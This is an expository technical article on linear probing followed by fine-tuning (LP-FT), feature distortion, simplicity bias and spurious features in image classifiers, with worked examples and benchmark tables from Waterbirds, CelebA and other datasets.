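# Modified linear probes as starting points for fine-tuning

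## Linear heads, fine-tuning and simple features

A modified linear probe is a single layer of weights fitted on top of a pretrained neural network, with the fitting altered so that the layer depends less on whichever cue in the training data is easiest to use. Engineers who adapt a pretrained network to a new task often fit a single layer first, then train the whole network from that starting point. If the layer comes to depend on a misleading cue in the first stage, the dependence may persist after the second. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analysed this two-stage procedure, and *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) proposed altering its first stage.

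### Encoder and head

Most of a network that classifies photographs of animals is an encoder, which turns each photograph $x$ into a feature vector $h$, a list of often a thousand or more numbers. Researchers also use "feature" to mean a property of the picture, such as the background colour, which may be spread over many of these numbers. The encoder comes from pretraining, an earlier and usually much larger training run on data that need not be labelled for the current task.

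On top of the encoder sits the linear head. For each class $c$ it holds a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and it scores the class by the weighted sum $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example with true class $y$ is $L = -\log p_y$. A probability of 0.9 on the right class costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The slope of this loss with respect to a weight vector has a short form:

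$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y])\, h$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An example therefore changes the weights in proportion to the error in its predicted probabilities, and barely changes them once $p_y$ is close to 1.

### Probing, fine-tuning, and one after the other

Kumar and colleagues write the predictor as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B$ is the encoder with parameters $B$ and $v$ is the head. Pretraining supplies the initial value $B_0$. Linear probing (LP) keeps $B$ at $B_0$ and trains only $v$ by gradient descent. The fitted head is a linear probe. Fine-tuning (FT) trains $v$ and $B$ together, starting from $B_0$ and usually a random head. LP-FT first fits the head on the frozen encoder, then trains both together, so it differs from plain fine-tuning only in the initial head. Practitioners had used LP-FT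 as a rule of thumb for years, and it takes little more compute than fine-tuning alone because the probing stage needs so little.

The case for LP-FT rests on its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Accuracy can be much lower OOD. Kumar and colleagues cite a pretrained ResNet-50, a common image network, which after fine-tuning on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 98% of new images from that dataset but only 82% of those in STL, another photograph collection. Across ten such pairs, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy ID and 59% OOD, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. LP-FT beat fine-tuning by about one point ID and ten points OOD. Kumar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning distorts features, creating a mismatch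 between those of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that starting from a probed head reduces this mismatch. However, the probed head can itself rely on the wrong features.

### Core, spurious and simple features

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs nearly all the cows stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. The animal's shape is a core feature because it determines the label wherever the animal stands. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in these photographs but would mislead the classifier about a cow on a beach. On ID test data, a classifier that uses only the background scores almost as well as one that uses the animal's shape, so ordinary testing will not distinguish them.

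A feature's simplicity depends on how complicated a rule has to be to get from the feature to the label, not on whether that rule will hold elsewhere. Telling a green background from a sandy yellow one takes little more than a threshold on average colour, while telling a cow from a camel by shape takes a much more complicated rule, so the spurious feature is the simple one here. If the animals were ravens and snowy owls, the darkness of the bird would be both simple and core. If barns stood behind most of the cows and tents behind most of the camels, the buildings would still be spurious, even though telling a barn from a tent is about as hard as telling a cow from a camel.

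A method that steers a classifier away from simple features helps if the simple feature is the spurious one, but it could do harm with the ravens and owls.

### Simplicity bias

Trained networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglect more complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. "Simple" was long a matter of intuition, until *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defined a feature's simplicity as the minimum number of linear pieces a piecewise-linear decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, since one class lies to the left and the other to the right. In a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate along a line in k separate bands, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

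They then built data with fifty coordinates, one linear and the other 49 each a 5-slab. Each coordinate was enough on its own to predict the label perfectly. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values among the examples, which broke its link to the label, and measured the network's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Shuffling the linear coordinate lowered the AUC to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 slabs at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the networks' raw scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did image networks on composite pictures of a digit and a photograph. When the linear coordinate was removed, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100%, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

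Using the simplest feature may do no harm when every feature is perfect, so Shah and colleagues tested a case where the simplest was less accurate. They added noise to the linear coordinate until the best rule on it was right only 95% of the time, and combined it with 49 seven-slab coordinates that each still allowed 100% accuracy. They searched 180 combinations of optimiser settings for each network. The best networks used only the noisy coordinate and got 94 to 95% on test data. The complex features would have given a better classifier even in-distribution, but training did not find it. Ensembles did not help in a similar test, because independently trained networks all relied on the same noisy coordinate and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs that an attacker has perturbed, also left the complex features unused.

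Referees of Shah and colleagues' paper questioned how far its findings extend beyond constructed data. In the reviews NeurIPS published in 2020, one pointed out that it is always possible to construct a dataset on which a given bias fails, and that the paper, which offers the number of linear pieces as a natural measure of simplicity, gives no way to count them outside data built to contain them. The meta-review added that there was no evidence of the bias hurting networks on natural images, where it is unclear whether a "feature" is a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) likewise attributes the reliance on semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of the bias, and gives a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features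 are simple, and their experiments show that the bias can be extreme but don't measure how often it is.

The amount of training data probably has a say in that. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, with one cost for describing the rule and another for describing the data once the rule is known. A complex feature costs more to describe but may save something on every example, so it pays for itself only once there are enough examples. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features along the path that optimal compressors would take. If two features predict equally well, the saving per example is zero and more data will not tip the balance. Adaptation tasks often have few labelled examples, which on this account is where a shortcut is most likely to win. (Shah's networks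 had 40,000 examples in the noisy experiment and still had not switched.)

### Gradient descent or the loss?

Shah and colleagues attribute the bias to standard training procedures such as stochastic gradient descent. Another referee in the NeurIPS reviews doubted this and suggested that cross-entropy may be the cause. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already identified an insufficiency of the cross-entropy loss as one reason why networks fail to respond to changes that matter for the task. They extended the loss to encourage networks to use every relevant feature.

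The slope formula above shows how this could happen. If the grass in a photograph has already raised the probability of "cow" to 0.99, the factor in front of $h$ has size 0.01, compared with 0.5 when the probability was one half. Anything the network could still learn about shape from that photograph therefore has a fiftieth of its original effect. This is called gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a small demonstration in which a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points in the plane. The network's boundary depends on both coordinates when no straight line can separate the classes, but if the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate is enough, the network ignores the other one.

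The bias towards simple features is hard to attribute to gradient descent or the loss alone. Gradient descent determines which feature the network learns first, and the loss determines how little signal is left for learning the others. Shah and colleagues' theorem for one-hidden-layer networks uses the hinge loss, so the bias is not unique to cross-entropy. But the hinge loss also ignores examples once the network classifies them with enough margin, which is the property suspected of contributing to the bias. The meta-review also criticised the proof for requiring extremely high-dimensional input. In their experiments, replacing stochastic gradient descent with two other common optimisers, Adam and RMSProp, made no difference. Activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside the network, also contribute, according to work reviewed in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). The dispute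 is less pressing for someone fitting a linear head, because an ordinary probe uses both gradient descent and cross-entropy, and either can be changed.

### When the bias helps

Simplicity bias is also seen as beneficial, because it is a leading explanation of why very large networks do not simply memorise their training data. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested how much of it is desirable in CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on pairs of images and captions. They measured the bias as the ratio between the model's sensitivity to low spatial frequencies (slow variations across the image) and to high ones (fast variations), rather than by counting linear pieces. A higher ratio means a stronger bias. For CLIP models built on ResNets, they raised the bias by smoothing the activation function with a parameter β, where 1 is the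 original function and smaller values are smoother. They then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10.

The ResNet-50 results show the tradeoff. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of images resembling CIFAR-10. The corruptions are of nine kinds, such as noise and blur. The attack (PGD) makes small pixel changes computed from the network's gradients.

| β | Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption | Accuracy under PGD attack |
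|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 90.9% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.4% | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.3% | 78.6% | 26.6% |

A stronger bias raised accuracy on the new pictures by two points but lowered it under attack by almost fifteen. Accuracy on corrupted pictures peaked at an intermediate level of bias. The best level also depended on the dataset and the architecture. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the ResNets did best on average with only mild smoothing. A vision transformer, which started with a stronger bias, did best when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias.

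None of this contradicts the slab experiments. CIFAR-10.1 is only a small shift from CIFAR-10 and has no planted shortcut that reverses. Low frequencies carry both the green of a pasture and the rough outline of a cow, so a stronger bias toward them need not mean more reliance on the background. But the CLIP results do show that simplicity is not always a fault to remove.

### Changing the head first

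The number of linear pieces in a decision boundary depends on whether one counts them in pixel space or in the encoder's feature space. Separating cows from camels by shape takes a very complicated boundary in raw pixels, but a good encoder may arrange its features so that a single linear boundary is enough. Shape is then as available to a linear head as the background is, even if the head relies on the background. Trivedi and colleagues cite Kirichenko et al. (2022), who found that networks learn both core and spurious features, and that retraining the classifier on a small reweighted dataset can shift its reliance to the core ones. Modified probes are based on the same idea. Since the encoder may already represent the core feature, it makes sense to change how the head is fitted before changing the encoder. This takes little compute because the encoder stays fixed while the head trains,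 but no way of fitting the head can recover a core feature that the encoder does not represent.

The benefit of a better starting point may still be lost during further training. Shah and colleagues took a network that relied only on 7-slab features and trained it further on data that also contained a linear feature. The network began to use the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs, which a randomly initialised network never learned to use. When they mixed its starting weights half and half with random ones, the trained network used only the linear feature.

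## Why the starting head affects what fine-tuning learns

A better head is only worth fitting if fine-tuning keeps some of the benefit. Kumar and colleagues proved, for a small linear model, that a poor starting head makes fine-tuning damage the features of unfamiliar inputs. A separate argument about simple features follows almost directly from the gradient formula. If the head relies mostly on one feature, fine-tuning develops that feature and neglects the others. The case for modifying the probe to counter simplicity bias relies on both arguments, but they do not fit together perfectly.

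### Two linear layers

Kumar and colleagues replace the deep encoder $g_B$ with a single matrix $B$, which turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features:

$$f(x) = v \cdot Bx$$

The setting has something like 10,000 input numbers and 100 features. The task is regression with squared-error loss. The right answer is always $y = v_\star \cdot B_\star x$, so only the inputs change between training and OOD testing. Pretraining supplies an encoder $B_0$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$. This distance ignores rotations, because rotating the features and the head together leaves every prediction the same. The training inputs span only a subspace $S$ of the input space, with perhaps 5,000 dimensions, and OOD inputs also point in directions outside it.

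One linear layer can represent any function that two linear layers in a row can. But training two layers is harder to analyse, because the gradient on each depends on the other. Many pairs of $v$ and $B$ fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point determines which pair gradient descent reaches.

For one example with error $r = v \cdot Bx - y$, the loss is $r^2$. A small change $\Delta B$ in the encoder changes the prediction by $v \cdot \Delta B\,x$, which gives these gradients:

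$$\frac{\partial r^2}{\partial B} = 2r\, v x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial r^2}{\partial v} = 2r\, Bx$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$, and multiplying the encoder's gradient by $u$ gives $2r\,v\,(x^\top u) = 0$. Training therefore leaves $Bu$, the pretrained features of $u$, unchanged, while the features of the training inputs change. Kumar and colleagues call this mismatch feature distortion. The prediction for $u$ still changes because the head changes. Training fits the head to the new features of the training inputs, but for $u$ the head multiplies the old features.

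### A two-dimensional example

The smallest case has two input numbers and one feature, so $B$ is a pair of weights and $v$ is a single number. Suppose the pretrained feature is perfect, with $B_0 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_\star = 2$, so the true predictor is $w_\star = (1.2, 1.6)$. Suppose also that every training input lies on the horizontal axis, for example $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 1.2$. Linear probing solves $0.6v = 1.2$ and gets $v = 2$, which gives the correct prediction for every input.

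For fine-tuning, the outcome depends on how the head and the encoder share the work. With vanishingly small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, training conserves the quantity

$$v v^\top - B B^\top$$

To check this, let $v$ change at the rate $-2r\,Bx$ and $B$ at the rate $-2r\,vx^\top$. Both $vv^\top$ and $BB^\top$ then change at the rate $-2r\,(Bx\,v^\top + v\,x^\top B^\top)$, so their difference stays constant. If the head grows, the encoder must grow too, and it can grow only along the training directions.

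Suppose the head starts at $v = 0$. The encoder's second weight stays at 0.8, so conservation gives $v^2 - b^2 = -0.36$, where $b$ is the first weight. Training ends when $vb = 1.2$, which gives $v \approx 1.02$ and $b \approx 1.18$. The fine-tuned predictor is about $(1.2, 0.81)$. It is correct for inputs on the horizontal axis, but for the input $(0, 1)$ it gives 0.81 instead of 1.6. Stopping earlier would not help, because the correct output requires $v = 2$ and $v$ only rises from 0 to 1.02 during training.

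*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) makes the seemingly opposite point that when a new head starts with small weights, as it usually does, the encoder may change relatively little while the head does most of the adapting. This also happens in the example if $v_\star$ is 0.1 instead of 2. The encoder's first weight then only moves from 0.600 to 0.608, and the error on the vertical axis is about 1%. The head started at zero in both cases, so the results differ because of how large it had to become compared with the encoder's weights.

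### The lower bound on OOD error

The general result is Theorem 3.3. It states that at every moment of fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

where $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the expected squared error on OOD inputs and $w_\star$ is the true predictor. Most of the terms describe the data and the encoder:

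- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over OOD inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their average squared size in the direction where they are smallest. If it is zero, the OOD inputs never enter some direction, and the bound becomes empty.
- $R_0$ is the set of input directions to which the pretrained encoder responds, and $S^\perp$ is the set of directions absent from the training data. The cosine is 0 if some direction in $R_0$ lies wholly within the training data. It is 0.8 in the example above.
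- $k$ is the number of features. The bound gets weaker as it grows.
- $\epsilon$ is the error of the pretrained features. One would expect worse features to raise the bound, but the formula subtracts $\epsilon$, because the errors of pretraining and of fine-tuning could in principle cancel. Kumar and colleagues think such a cancellation very unlikely but did not rule it out.

The remaining term, $\varphi$, is the head alignment error, and it is the only one that the choice of starting head $v_0$ can alter:

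$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2\right|$$

The alignment error is zero when the head starts at $v_\star$ and $\lVert v_\star\rVert^2$ when it starts at zero. A random head is not much better than a zero one. Kumar and colleagues show that a head with normally distributed weights will probably have a substantial alignment error, whatever the variance of those weights, because its component along $v_\star$ is unlikely to be the right size. In the example, with OOD inputs of unit size in both directions, $\varphi$ is 4, the bound is 0.36, and the actual error is 0.79.

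The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some point during fine-tuning the network is nearly right everywhere. Outside the training directions, its features are still the pretrained ones, which are nearly correct, so its head must be close to $v_\star$. The head started far from $v_\star$, so it must have moved a long way. By the conservation law, the encoder must then also have moved along the training directions. With these altered features, a head close to $v_\star$ gives wrong answers on the training inputs, which contradicts the assumption.

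Kumar and colleagues also proved that as $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's, provided that the training data vary in every feature direction. In-distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error when the features are imperfect, because it can adjust the encoder until a head fits the training data exactly, while no head on the frozen encoder can do so.

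### Starting from a probed head

The obvious remedy is to start from a head with a small $\varphi$, and finding one by linear probing takes little compute. Proposition 3.7 supports this formally in the case of perfect pretrained features, where $B_0$ equals $B_\star$ up to a rotation. In that case, fine-tuning from the probed head has no OOD error, whereas starting from a random head gives a positive OOD error throughout training.

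With perfect features, the probe recovers $v_\star$ exactly, so every training error $r$ is zero. Both gradients above contain $r$ as a factor, so they are zero too, and fine-tuning changes no parameters. The proposition therefore shows that fine-tuning does no damage when there is nothing left to learn, a situation in which nobody would fine-tune because linear probing is already perfect. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a first cut. For imperfect features, they could prove only the lower bound on the error, not an upper bound that would guarantee a good result from a good head. In the slides for their conference talk, they call LP-FT "just a starting point" and leave open what to do when linear probing works badly.

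So the case for LP-FT on real networks rests on the comparison across ten distribution shifts, for which Kumar and colleagues chose all settings on ID data:

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

LP-FT beat fine-tuning on all ten shifts, by almost ten points on average. The lead falls to about eight points without DomainNet, where training uses sketches and testing uses photographs, paintings and clip art. Fine-tuning scored 55.5% on DomainNet and LP-FT scored 80.7%. LP-FT does not always beat the frozen probe, however. In Living-17, the task is to identify the kind of animal in a photograph, and the test species are absent from training, such as polar bears after training on black bears. With two CLIP encoders, LP-FT scored about 1.5 points lower OOD on this dataset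 than linear probing alone, though far above fine-tuning.

Two further results are consistent with the theory. When Kumar and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point using the OOD data itself, fine-tuning's OOD accuracy rose only to 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%. With a weaker pretrained encoder on Living-17, fine-tuning did better OOD than linear probing (71% against 66%), as expected if the effect depends entirely on having good features to damage.

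### How far the features move

Kumar and colleagues also measured distortion directly, as the distance between an image's feature vectors before and after training. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009, nearly twenty times less. Across five datasets, LP-FT reduced the movement for ID images by factors ranging from about nine on satellite images to about a thousand on DomainNet.

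The reduction is striking, but the difference between how far ID and OOD features moved is only 11% on Living-17, although ID features moved further in nine of the ten comparisons. In the linear model, the features of inputs outside the training directions do not move at all. A small difference is no surprise, since photographs of polar bears share a great deal with photographs of black bears, but it leaves room for other explanations of why fine-tuning does badly OOD.

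The starting head may not account for all of the reduction either. Kumar and colleagues noticed that LP-FT tends to do best with a smaller learning rate than fine-tuning, and smaller steps change the features less whichever head is used. Trivedi and colleagues report that on DomainNet and Living-17 they needed very small learning rates, down to $3 \times 10^{-7}$, to get acceptable results from LP-FT. They also had to freeze the parameters of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features during training.

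Trivedi and colleagues prefer to measure distortion with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for two sets of features that is 1 when they are the same up to rotation and scale. CKA between the pretrained and adapted encoders was 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on DomainNet after LP-FT, compared with 0.78 and 0.61 after fine-tuning. LP-FT changed the encoder more on CIFAR-10, where CKA was 0.79. They conclude that the probe matters most on tasks close to the pretraining data, where the network ends up near its starting point. Improving the probed solution is the natural thing to try if the network stays that close to it.

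### What the head passes back to the encoder

None of this involves simplicity. The argument about simple features is easiest to follow with two classes, labelled $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. The head then needs only one score, $s = v \cdot h$ (leaving out the offset), and the softmax reduces to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ for class 1. The cross-entropy loss has slope $p - y$ with respect to the score, and the score has slope $v$ with respect to the features, so

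$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p - y)\, v$$

The encoder learns from an example only through this vector. The factor $p - y$ is the same for all features, so the head's weights alone determine how the gradient divides among them.

In an example with invented numbers, an image shows a cow on grass, and $y$ is 1 for "cow". The encoder has a simple feature for the background and a core feature for the animal's shape. Each feature is one input multiplied by one encoder weight, both equal to 1. The probe has a weight of 3 on the background and 0.3 on shape, so the score is 3.3, the probability of "cow" is 0.964, and the error is 0.036.

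The gradient on the shape feature is a tenth of that on the background feature, so a small training step increases the encoder's weight for shape by a tenth as much. The head then multiplies that increase by 0.3 instead of 3, so the effect on the score is a hundredth as large. In general, the effect through the encoder is proportional to the square of the head's weight, which is 0.09 for shape and 9 for background.

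If both features instead have a weight of 1.65, the score on this photograph and the error stay the same, but the two features get equal gradients and contribute equally to the change in the score. The shape feature's contribution is thirty times what it was with the lopsided head.

The overall difference is smaller than a hundredfold because fine-tuning also trains the head. The head's weights change in proportion to the features, which are equal here, so this part of the update adds the same amount to each, 1 in the same units. The totals are 10 for the background and 1.09 for shape, which is still a ratio of about nine to one.

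At the exact minimum of a probe's loss, the errors cancel across the training set for each feature. In an encoder as small as this one, the total gradient on the encoder is then also zero, so fine-tuning leaves the lopsided weights unchanged. A deep encoder has many more parameters, and the errors need not cancel on them, so fine-tuning does change it.

A more serious objection is that the background feature may not continue to represent the background. In the illustration each feature has its own input, but in a real encoder every feature can depend on the whole picture. The strong gradient on the background feature also strengthens any connections to it from the animal's shape, so the encoder could learn about shape through the coordinate with the large weight. How often this happens has to be determined by experiment, not from the formula.

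### How long an imbalance lasts

The formula describes one step, but a fine-tuning run has thousands. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that sufficiently wide attention-based networks stay close to a linear approximation around their pretrained weights during fine-tuning. They wanted to explain why a few passes over the data are enough, and their guarantee covers error on the fine-tuning task, not on shifted data. But if a network trains this way, it keeps the slopes it starts with. In the cow example, the ratio of 9 to 0.09 would then hold for the whole run. For networks that learn new features during fine-tuning, there is no guarantee that the ratio holds or that it changes.

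The example has one encoder weight and one head weight per feature, which makes it a diagonal linear network. This is a standard model for theorists because they can work out where its training ends. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) used such networks to study what fine-tuning keeps from pretraining in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They reset the head to the same value for every feature, which corresponds to the even head of 1.65 and 1.65, and let the encoder's weights differ.

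An even head turns out not to guarantee even treatment. In one limiting case, where the weights start out tiny and pretraining concentrates them in the encoder, fine-tuning chooses among all the solutions that fit the data the one with the smallest value of

$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_i^{\text{pre}}|}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the weight that the fine-tuned network as a whole gives to feature $i$, and $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the weight it had after pretraining. The penalty for using a feature is a tenth as large if pretraining made that feature ten times as strong. If the encoder represents backgrounds more strongly than shapes, a balanced head removes the advantage backgrounds had in the head but not the one they have in the encoder. In other cases, such as when the head is reset to a very large value, the penalty does not depend on pretraining. Anguita and colleagues tested the effect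 of the head's size in an image network and found that shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data. They did not vary which features the head favoured.

### Does a good head mean a head that avoids simple features?

For Kumar and colleagues, a good starting head is close to $v_\star$. Their model does not define simple features, and spurious features do surprisingly little harm in it. Suppose that $v_\star$ has a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on the background, and that the two agree in 95% of the training photographs. Shape predicts the answer exactly, so any weight on the background causes errors on the other 5%. Linear probing therefore finds $v_\star$ and ignores the background.

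In practice, the encoder's version of the core feature is noisy. The background therefore carries some information about the label that the shape feature lacks, and a probe that minimises its training loss will use it. How much weight the background gets depends on the noise, the strength of the correlation and the size of the features. A feature's simplicity has no direct effect, because a linear head only multiplies each feature by a weight. It is plausible that simple features are usually larger or cleaner in a pretrained encoder, but this is a conjecture, and nothing in the theory of feature distortion supports it.

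The linear model does go wrong if background and shape agree perfectly. Suppose, again as an illustration, that in every training example the background feature is exactly three times the shape feature, and the right answer equals the shape feature. Many heads fit these data. Gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest one, which has a weight of 0.3 on background and 0.1 on shape, so nine tenths of the prediction comes from the background. For an animal in the wrong place, with shape at 1 and background at −3, this head predicts −0.8 when the answer is 1. Fine-tuning from it changes nothing because all the training errors are zero. In Proposition 3.7, LP-FT is safe because the parameters never move, but here that preserves the mistake. Kumar's proposition does not cover this case because it assumes that the training data vary in every feature direction, and these data never vary in the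 direction that would separate shape from background.

The lower bound, however, does not require a random starting head, so it also applies to a badly probed one. The probe in this illustration has $\varphi^2 = 0.99$, where a head of zeros would have 1, so by this measure it is hardly better than no probe. This is the firmest link between the two arguments, because a head that relies on a spurious feature *instead of* the core one is misaligned, and there is a proof that misaligned heads cause harm.

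The alignment error $\varphi$ can be zero even when a head relies on the spurious feature *as well as* the core one. For example, a head with a weight of 3 on the background and 1 on shape has a product of 1 with $v_\star$, which is the correct value. So $\varphi$ is zero and the bound does not indicate a problem, although the background dominates every prediction. The alignment error depends only on the head's component along $v_\star$. A modified probe that removed the excess weight on the background would be clearly better, but $\varphi$ would not change.

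Trivedi and colleagues draw this connection from measurements instead. LP-FT had the best average rank across all measures, but it did worse than plain fine-tuning on resistance to adversarial attack and worse than linear probing on ID calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Because LP-FT limits distortion but still falls short on these two measures, they argue that limiting distortion is not enough and that simplicity bias needs attention too. The measurements support the first claim but don't establish that simplicity bias is the missing factor. The high CKA scores also don't prove that a reliance on simple features persists, because CKA compares the encoder's features, not the head.

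*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) comes closest to proving persistence. The network it studies starts fine-tuning with a working predictor, in which some features are relevant to the new task and others may not be. The paper shows that training favours solutions that reuse these inherited features. A new feature incurs a penalty proportional to its weight, while an inherited feature incurs none as long as its weight keeps its sign, however large the weight becomes.

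When the inherited features are all relevant, this saves a lot of data. If the task needs $s$ features out of $d$ and the network lacks only $m$ of them, then without noise about $s + m\log d$ examples are enough, because fine-tuning only has to search for the missing features among all $d$. But inherited irrelevant features don't have to be searched for either, and they can remain after fine-tuning. Declèves and colleagues prove that, with noisy data and a suitable stopping rule, fine-tuning finds every relevant feature, corrects relevant ones that started with the wrong sign, and adds no new irrelevant ones.

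They do not prove that these always remain, and their test data come from the same source as the training data. Their starting predictor is also independent of the fine-tuning data. A linear probe is worse off because it is trained on those data. If they led the probe to rely on the background, they probably contain little that would correct it during fine-tuning.

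## Checking whether the head is the problem

A modified probe can only help if the encoder already represents the core feature, an ordinary head gives that feature too little weight, and fine-tuning stays close enough to its starting point for the initial head to affect the result. An engineer can check all three conditions before changing the probe, and most of the checks take minutes.

### Worst-group accuracy

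Worst-group accuracy is more revealing than average accuracy. It is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, with the test data divided into one group for each combination of label and spurious feature.

Two image benchmarks recur in this work. In Waterbirds, photographs of birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds such as gulls from landbirds such as woodpeckers. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The two mismatched groups contain 184 and 56 of the 4,795 images. A classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on such data and 0% on both mismatched groups. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond women make up 14% of the images and blond men 1%.

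The worst group is often small, so its measured accuracy is noisy. With 50 test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Low worst-group accuracy shows that the model relies on the spurious feature, but not whether the encoder or the head is at fault. If the spurious feature can be removed from the input, testing the model without it is a quick way to find out. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. A ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on the ordinary images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. Training on grey images from the start gave only a slightly higher 95.5%. A network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds still scored 94% on grey backgrounds, against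 38.4% on ordinary ones. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had too much influence on their predictions.

### Refitting the head on balanced data

Backgrounds are unusually easy to remove. Deep feature reweighting, the method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, works for any spurious feature that someone can label, and it produces a usable classifier as well as a diagnosis. It has five steps:

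1. Fine-tune the network on the training data in the usual way, without any correction.
2. Take a held-out set with labels for both the class and the spurious feature. Keep every example from the smallest group, and drop examples at random from the others until all groups are the same size.
3. Run these examples through the frozen encoder once, save the feature vectors, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
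4. Discard the old head and fit a new one by logistic regression, which is a linear probe with cross-entropy loss. Add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Choose its strength by worst-group accuracy on half of the held-out data, then refit on all of it.
5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random subsets and average the weights.

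In the balanced set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so the background alone carries no information about the label. Any weight the head puts on the background adds noise to the predictions.

The method needs little data. On Waterbirds the balanced set has about 500 images, fewer than the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 produces, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy drops from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging three fits also helps, raising accuracy on CelebA from about 85% to 88.6%.

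The table shows accuracy before and after refitting, along with two variations on how the encoder was trained.

| Encoder | Head | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | Original | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | Refitted | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Pretrained only | Refitted | 88.7% | 89.7% | 73.1% | 80.9% |
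| Trained from scratch on the task | Refitted | 53.9% | 62.6% | 85.0% | 87.6% |

Refitting the head of the fine-tuned network roughly matches Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for all the training data. Group DRO scores 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Refitting lowers average accuracy by about four points on each dataset, because the spurious feature helps prediction when the data resemble the training set.

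LP-FT trains its probe on the pretrained encoder before any fine-tuning, so that is the encoder that matters here. On Waterbirds, a good head on this encoder comes within about four points of the best result, so the core feature is already linearly available. On CelebA, a good head falls fifteen points short, possibly because ImageNet, the pretraining dataset, has many classes of bird and none for hair colour.

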